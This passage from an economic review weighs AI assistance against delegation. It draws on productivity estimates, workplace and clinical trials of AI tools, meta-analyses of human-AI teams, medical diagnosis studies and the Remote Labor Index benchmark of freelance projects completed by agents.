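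Another estimate comes from records of how people use AI. In September 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, said that current models, as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US labour productivity. 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports that McCrory based this on how long users' actual tasks take, and that the gains would spread through the economy over a decade. McCrory also said that current use looks more like skilled people getting help than like wholesale replacement of jobs. If so, most of the 1.8 points come from assistance and reviewed delegation. McCrory's estimate is nine times what AI adds to annual growth in Tool World, which suggests that RAND's model greatly understates what tools can do.

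The figure is probably too high, because 赵's account mentions no deduction for failed work or time spent checking. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 20 minutes with AI, an apparent saving of 40 minutes. If checking takes another 10 minutes, and one result in five is so bad that the person has to start again by hand, the average time rises to 42 minutes and the saving falls to 18. If this were typical, the productivity estimate would shrink by more than half, but it would still be several times the Tool World figure. The estimate also assumes that models don't improve, which tends to make it too low.

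### When review becomes the constraint

| Estimate | Gain from AI | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma, Tool World | 0.2 points of growth a year | Assistance, in research only |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.66% higher productivity after ten years | Assistance and partial automation |
| McCrory, from usage | 1.8 points of productivity growth a year | Assistance and delegation with review |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial and extreme | GDP 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030 | Delegation, reviewed or not |
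| Sytsma, Agent World | 4.0 points of growth a year | Work that needs no person |

None of these estimates compares the same AI's work with and without human review, which is what a rule requiring human approval would change. A rough calculation shows when the difference would be large. Suppose the AI's work costs nothing and always succeeds, checking it takes 20% of the time the task used to take, and the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions.

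| Share of work that AI does | Output per human hour, no review | Output per human hour, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.14 times | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 100% | No limit | 5 times |

At the levels of AI use in the substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030, reviewing all of AI's work would sacrifice roughly a quarter of the gain or less. If AI did 90% of the work, review would sacrifice more than two-thirds of it. A government could therefore introduce a human approval requirement that sacrifices a fairly small share of the gain at first but a very large share later, even if the rule stays the same. Faster checking would delay that increase. If review took 5% of the original time, output per hour could still rise almost sevenfold with AI doing 90% of the work.

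## Controlled experiments on AI that assists workers

Any estimate of what AI adds to the economy starts from an assumption about how much time it saves. Experiments can measure this directly by giving an AI tool to some workers and comparing them with others who do the same work without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI usually raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments. Much of this evidence comes from tools that suggest a reply or finish a programmer's line of code. These tools are good examples of assistive AI, but today's models can do far more.

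### Customer support

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support workers whose company gradually introduced an AI tool that ran on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. The economists compared workers who already had the tool with those still waiting for it, so the study was not strictly an experiment.

The gain averaged 15% but varied widely with skill and experience. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the best workers sped up only a little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers with AI and two months' experience did as well as workers without AI who had more than six months' experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the software picked up the best workers' habits and passed them on, since weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. The best workers followed the suggestions more and more despite the drop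 in quality, so future versions may have fewer original answers to learn from.

For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen support workers an AI assistant based on its Qwen models, while another 3,045 worked without it. Ni and colleagues found that access to the tool cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1%, or about six seconds. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The company's rules on refunds and exchanges had not changed, so workers could diagnose a problem faster but had no new way to solve it.

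These averages are small partly because workers sent or edited the AI's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions in every chat would shorten chats by about 4%.

The effect on quality depended heavily on the worker. Among the fifth with the lowest ratings before the trial, ratings rose by 0.81 points. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back. All the participants had been in the job for less than a year, so even these top performers were newcomers. Overreliance is unlikely to explain their decline, because they used the AI less than anyone else. Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI disrupted how they handled several chats at once, since those who used it spent longer in other conversations before returning to a waiting customer. But the evidence is only suggestive.

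### Writing and consulting

Two well-known trials from 2023 found a similar levelling effect in office work. Noy and Zhang gave some participants in an online experiment access to ChatGPT for professional writing tasks. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* summarises the result as large time savings, concentrated among less skilled writers. Dell'Acqua and others tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, whose productivity rose by 12–25% on 18 tasks that resembled their daily work. But on some tasks beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants did worse with it than without it. Newer models can do much more, so the trial no longer shows which tasks are beyond AI's abilities.

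### Coding assistants in 2022 and 2023

The most widely quoted figure for programmers is that AI makes them 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, traces it to a single two-hour exercise. Researchers at GitHub, which sells Copilot, tested the tool by asking 95 developers to write a small web server in JavaScript.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports more realistic tests of Copilot, which three companies ran on their own staff. At the time, Copilot mainly completed code as the developer typed. The researchers counted pull requests, the packages of finished code that a developer submits for review.

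| Company | Developers | Experiment | Increase in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | Jul–Dec 2023 | 18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept–Oct 2023 | 54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 4,867 analysed | | 26% | 10 points |

The combined result is compatible with a true effect of about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's experiment has a statistically significant result on its own. Accenture also ran a second experiment, but abandoned it after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. A rough analysis of the remaining data suggests that pull requests fell, but the margin of error is very large. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

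The figures describe developers who used Copilot. Around 30–40% of developers never tried it, although it was free and built into their software. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, while at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

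In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that most challenged this picture. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

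The developers took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). Both they and outside experts had expected AI to save time, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

This result may be compatible with the Copilot trials. In customer support, too, the people who already did the job well gained least, and few programmers know their code as well as METR's participants did. METR's trial also had only 16 participants, too few to establish much about programmers in general.

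METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. In February, METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. The ten who had been in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers finished them 4% faster. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a substantial speed-up to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

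Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves no time on five of them and eight hours on each of the other five, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 60. If the developer leaves out of the study three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see a cut from 70 hours to 54, which is 23% instead of the 40% across all ten tasks.

Agents also make time harder to measure, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't estimate by how much. The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to the particular tools and people studied, and it no longer describes programming with AI.

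*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that earlier field experiments compared having AI with not having it, so they can't show what a better model adds. One way around this is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR did this in a November pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program that trains an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

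The pilot suggests that people who work with AI can still gain a lot from better models. But it covers only one task, on which success is unusually easy to measure. It also had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show the total benefit of AI help. The more of the work a model does by itself, the more such a result reflects delegation rather than assistance.

### One radiologist instead of two

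A trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how the same software can assist one worker and replace another. Normally, two radiologists examine every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to screening with AI. The AI rated each examination to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them find suspicious areas.

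*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. The remaining cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. These were 12% less common with AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the result met the trial's main goal of showing that AI-supported screening does not lead to substantially more of them. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear.

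Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the number of readings, according to ICT&amp;health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If every examination would otherwise be read exactly twice, this means only about one in eight still got a second reading.

The trial by Gommers and colleagues is among the strongest evidence for assistive AI because it was large and randomised, and it measured health outcomes as well as speed. A radiologist still looked at every image, and patients were better off, but the second radiologist's task mostly disappeared. Whether anyone loses a job as a result depends on how many radiologists there are and how much other work they have. Cheaper readings probably won't lead to many more mammograms, because screening programmes invite women by age. But according to ecancer, the researchers argue that AI could help where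 health workers are scarce, and there the radiologists would move on to other patients.

The trial tested both uses of AI together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from helping radiologists see more and how much came from directing a second reader to the riskiest cases. An employer who wanted only the first effect could have kept two radiologists for every image, but that would have required nearly twice as many readings.

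### Whether people learn from AI help

People can produce more during a trial while learning less. This matters for their future pay, and for safety if they are supposed to supervise AI later.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic tested how using AI affects people's learning of an unfamiliar programming library. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 mostly junior engineers completed two coding tasks, with or without AI, then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. AI users finished in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is more credible because Anthropic sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this outcome.

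Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Engineers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener learners.

Other experiments on learning have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, however, AI improved immediate performance, but people did worse by about 0.42 standard deviations once they had to work without it. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for text or solutions. Brynjolfsson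 and colleagues found that when the support software broke down, workers who had been using it were still more productive than before they had it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, come closest to directly comparing assistance with delegation. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used GPT-4.1 as an agent that edited the code itself. The other used the same model as a chatbot that could only explain syntax and supply short generic snippets, so those students had to write the program themselves.

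Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own programs much less. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had written it themselves did better. Most students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

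This is only one classroom-sized experiment with a model that is now old, but its results suggest that having an AI do the work can increase output while teaching users less than having the same AI help them do it themselves. A firm that pays for finished software may have little reason to choose the approach that teaches more, especially if its programmers may soon leave for another employer.

### From a task to a firm

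If AI makes one task faster, the effect on a whole job depends on how much of the job that task takes up and whether people can make good use of the extra output. In a July note on AI researchers, METR (2026) gives a formula for this:

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*U* is the increase in the researcher's total output, *β* is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding becomes. *σ* measures how easily more code can make up for less of the researcher's other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. At *σ* = 0, more code can't make up for any reduction in that work.

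Suppose coding took up 40% of the time and AI triples its speed.

| Can extra code replace other work? | Total output |
|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 1.36 times |
| To some extent (*σ* approaches 1) | 1.55 times |
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | 1.80 times |

METR does not know which value of *σ* is right for AI research, so it tries a range.

Slower steps can also hold back a whole team. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because firms that adopted early may have differed in other ways. After firms introduced agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. The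 extra code piled up at review, where colleagues took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of it back. A trial that measured only the time taken to write code would miss this extra work for reviewers. The bottleneck gives firms another reason to replace human reviewers with AI.

People also change what they work on when they have AI. In a survey from May, METR (2026) distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value, and gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. AI appears to save the days it might have taken to build by hand, but without AI the researcher might sensibly not have built it at all. Trials that assign everyone the same task avoid this problem, but they can't show which tasks people would choose.

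MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

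## Experiments that compare human–AI teams with AI working alone

A trial that gives AI to some workers and withholds it from others can show that AI helps people, but not that the work still needs them. Suppose lawyers find 60% of the errors in a set of contracts on their own and 75% with an AI tool, but the tool finds 85% by itself. The tool helps the lawyers, yet using it alone would catch more errors. The Swedish mammography trial did not test whether AI alone would do as well as radiologists using it, because a radiologist looked at every image in both groups.

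To compare assistance with delegation, researchers have to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. They call the result synergy if the team beats both. Kulveit and colleagues propose this design for their trial on software bugs, but the design is still uncommon. A recent review of generative AI covers 451 experiments that compare people with and without AI, and only 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone.

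### The average result

The best-known summary is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

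Human–AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the teams did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference. The result varied a lot with the task and with whether the human or the AI was better at it.

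| Experiments | Team's score compared with the better partner's |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| Person alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone better than person alone | −0.54 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero. The difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant, however. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. An illustration needs an idea, which a person may be better at, and a lot of routine detail, which AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

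The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53, but teams did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. That shortfall looks larger than the one from 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. There is no good evidence that teams have become better or worse relative to their stronger member.

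The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because researchers compare the team with whichever partner scored higher. When the two partners are about equally good, chance inflates that higher score, especially in small experiments. On the other hand, both reviews include only peer-reviewed papers, many of which tested models that are now old. As AI gets better than people at more tasks, more work will fall into the category where teams did worst in 2024, unless people also get better at using it.

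### How a person can lower the score

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did several tasks with help from an AI system that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

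An example shows why that judgement matters so much. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, on average, both are right on 72, both are wrong on 2, and they disagree on 26. The AI is right on 18 of those 26.

| How the doctor settles disagreements | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 80% |
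| Tosses a coin | 85% |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90% |
| Always recognises who is right | 98% |

To improve on the AI alone, the doctor has to settle more than 69% of disagreements with the AI correctly. If we assume that people's mistakes on the hotel reviews were unrelated to the AI's, they settled about 60% of disagreements correctly, while always trusting the AI would have settled 69% correctly.

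The potential gain depends on how much the human's mistakes differ from the AI's. If an AI answers 90% of questions correctly, and a doctor choosing between its answers and their own gets every question wrong that the AI gets wrong, the team can't score more than 90%. A less accurate partner can still help if it makes different mistakes, but the team has to recognize when that partner is right.

A person who has information the AI lacks has a more definite reason to overrule it. An X-ray might show a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient's notes record a persistent cough, pneumonia becomes more likely, but an AI that has only the image can't take the cough into account.

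### The radiology experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment that Autor and Manyika cite, in which an AI tool's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. The 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. They saw the X-rays alone, with predictions from an AI tool called CheXpert, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

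In the latest version of the study, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it used only the image. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, while seeing the predictions did not help.

On average, the gains and losses from the AI's predictions cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but hurt the accuracy of those who were confident, correctly or not, that nothing was wrong. A perfectly rational radiologist would never lose accuracy on average from extra information, because they could ignore it.

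Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

"AI evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner sets both *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only what the prediction adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent even though both opinions came partly from the same X-ray.

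For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 75% likely (odds of 3 to 1), and the AI's prediction would triple those odds if it were independent evidence. If it is independent, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 90% (9 to 1). If it reflects only a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, the estimate should stay at 75%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) will say 84% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

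Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should handle each case, taking the cost of radiologists' time into account. In most cases the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the two together, although that would change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions correctly with their own judgment. The radiologists in the study had seen 50 examples of the AI's predictions beforehand, much less practice than they would get from years of using it.

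### Was the tool to blame?

Autor and Manyika write that CheXpert made radiologists less accurate, though the experiment found no significant change on average. They blame the tool, arguing that its designers built it to read scans in place of a radiologist, not to work with one. It couldn't use a patient's history or explain its conclusions, so a radiologist who disagreed with it could only choose between its reading and their own. Two doctors who disagree can discuss why, and may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had considered.

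The experiment gives some idea of what radiologists and AI could achieve by working together better with the same information. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an ideal combination of their separate estimates would be more accurate than 86% of radiologists, while the AI alone is more accurate than 78%. The improvement is real but not huge. A discussion between the radiologist and the AI might do better if it led the radiologist to look again at something both had missed.

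Autor and Manyika's examples give mixed support for collaboration. They cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which combining doctors' and AI models' diagnoses gave correct answers in 15 to 20% more cases than AI alone, because the two tended to miss different things. They also cite AMIE, a research system that questions patients by text and comes from Google, where Manyika works. They say a doctor who used AMIE did better than one working alone on 30 of 32 measures. But *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which summarises recent studies in medicine, lists the AMIE study as a comparison between doctors and the AI alone. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 66% of cases and the AI's in 78%, so the study is better evidence for automation than for collaboration.

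The evidence on explanations is also mixed. In the 2024 review, teams did no better when the AI explained its answers. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't report that explanations helped teams beat whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

A fair test of Autor and Manyika's argument would randomly assign radiologists to work with no AI, a tool that only shows predictions, or a tool that explains its reasoning and answers questions. Both tools would use the same model. The researchers would also test the AI alone and give it the clinical history, since otherwise the team might do better just because the radiologist had more information. If only the radiologists whose tool explained its reasoning and answered questions outperformed the AI alone, that would support their argument. If the AI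 alone outperformed both groups even after the radiologists had practiced with the tools for months, the problem would probably not be the design of the tool.

### Doctors, chatbots and agents

Chatbots allow a rough version of this test because doctors can question them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight studies from 2024 to 2026. Three of them report scores for doctors alone, AI alone and the two together.

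| Task | AI model | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about patients' care, five written cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Including the right diagnosis in a list of ten, 302 difficult cases | PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In each study, doctors did better with AI than without it, but never better than the AI alone. In the second study, doctors with AI and the AI alone performed almost equally well, so a hospital that used the team would take up a doctor's time for about the same quality. These results suggest that being able to talk to an AI system is not enough for a team to outperform it. But GPT-4 is a general-purpose chatbot, so the results don't rule out that a system designed for collaboration would do better.

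The other five studies compared doctors only with AI, not with human–AI teams. In one, OpenAI's o1 gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients and got the diagnosis exactly or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. Another came closer to testing delegation by having AI agents work through past emergency cases in a copy of a hospital's record system, where they had to request procedures as well as make a diagnosis. On 311 cases, the agents were right 88% of the time and doctors 78%. The agents also requested 54% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38% for doctors.

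The largest gap comes from MAI-DxO, a system Microsoft presented in October 2026 in the journal *Science* and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It runs several simulated doctors that propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth their cost. Both the AI and the human doctors had to work through each case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests.

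*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes a test of Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, that included 304 of the hardest cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, while general physicians diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

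These are large differences, and they are not limited to rare diseases. But simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient, noticing that someone looks much sicker than the notes suggest, and getting useful answers from someone confused or frightened. A published case also has a known answer and enough clues to reach it. Many real patients have nothing serious, and an AI system good at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients. The doctors may also have been the wrong comparison. 박 cites TechCrunch's point that hospitals would normally send cases this difficult to specialists or a team of doctors.

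None of these figures is for doctors who used MAI-DxO. A doctor with the system might score higher than 83% by catching its mistakes, or lower by overruling its correct answers. The results are strong evidence that general physicians should have access to such a system, but they don't show whether it should advise them or work without them. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

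### Dividing the work instead of sharing each decision

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Teams can also divide the work so that each partner does the parts it does best, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Teams in those three did slightly better than the better partner working alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better partner alone. The division may not have caused the improvement, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

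The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested a division of this kind in a field experiment in 2025. They randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Interviews by the AI led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people staying for at least 30 days. Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

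The experiment shows that a firm can get better results by having AI conduct entire interviews while people still make the most important decision, whom to hire. No group of recruiters used AI during their own interviews, so the experiment can't show whether assistance would have worked even better. The result also depends on interviews being easy to separate from the hiring decision. A recruiter can judge a candidate from a record of the interview, but a surgeon can't as easily take over halfway through an operation.

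Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing X-rays between AI and radiologists by case. If software sends the clear X-rays to the AI and the difficult ones to a radiologist, this may be the most accurate arrangement on average, and it is cheaper than having a radiologist read everything. But the clear cases are then fully delegated to the AI, with no human looking at them, so those patients' safety depends on how accurately the software identifies which cases are clear.

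Involving people may still be worthwhile even where it lowers the average score, because an average treats all mistakes alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that preventing a few disastrous errors can justify a small loss of accuracy elsewhere. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test of 31 AI models on 100 real medical consultations, in which the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. The test doesn't show how many of these errors a doctor would have caught, and most experiments comparing human–AI teams with AI alone are too small to show this for rarer errors. If an AI system makes a fatal mistake once in a thousand cases, a trial with 311 cases has a 73% chance of including none.

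## Benchmarks and company records of work delegated end to end

The medical studies gave AI a single case with a known answer. Paid work often takes days and ends with a finished product that a customer accepts or rejects. Researchers have built a benchmark from real commissions to measure how often AI can deliver such a product alone, and some companies have described large projects they handed to agents.

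### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them sourced from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs, video games and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200, but some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

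An agent receives the same written brief and files the professional had, and returns finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

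The professional's version passes by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail sometimes, so a score of 100% is a higher standard than a hired person would meet.

Evaluators spent about 11 minutes on each piece of work, long enough to notice that half a video is missing but perhaps not to find a mistake in the dimensions of a machine part. They agreed with one another 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of it at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

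The benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out physical work, teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take months to appear. Leaving these out probably raises AI's score. The benchmark also leaves out back-end programming, the part of websites and apps that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser, and this omission probably lowers AI's score.

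### From six projects to about a hundred

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model that succeeds on 41.3% of projects. The other recent scores below come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

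| Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (October 2025) | 2.1% |
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2 more than doubled the previous version's score. But the automation rate counts a cheap logo and a $10,000 animation equally. If the newer models also do best on cheap projects, an automation rate of 41.3% represents less than 41.3% of the work by value.

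Even so, the rise changes what a client should do. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $200 for a job, an attempt by an agent costs $20, and checking the result costs $10. The client hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails. With a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first costs $225 on average, more than hiring the freelancer directly. With a 41.3% success rate, the average falls to about $147. Trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds more than 15% of the time.

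The saving depends on someone checking the work, because a client who accepted everything would get unacceptable work 59 times out of 100. The score therefore supports delegation with review, not unsupervised operation. Another of Mazeika and colleagues' measures, "autoflation", tracks how far the total cost of the projects falls when the cheapest acceptable version of each is used, whether from a person or an AI. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of the time people spend finding them.

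### What the failures look like

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. Some of the work had several faults.

| Fault | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Others drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next, or a floor plan that did not match the client's sketch. Mazeika and colleagues say many of these faults arose because agents could not check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation.

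A client would spot most of these faults immediately, but those that remain in 2026 may be harder to spot. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 tests its own work as it goes and reads detailed images, which should help most with missing pieces and broken files. If so, a larger share of the failures will be complete, working products that aren't good enough, and a client needs more time and expertise to recognise those.

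Success rates vary across delegated work, though. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score in Anthropic's table at 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4%.

### Bun: 11 days, one engineer

Companies have also delegated projects much larger than anything in the Remote Labor Index. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically, and describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) on Bun's website. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the move.

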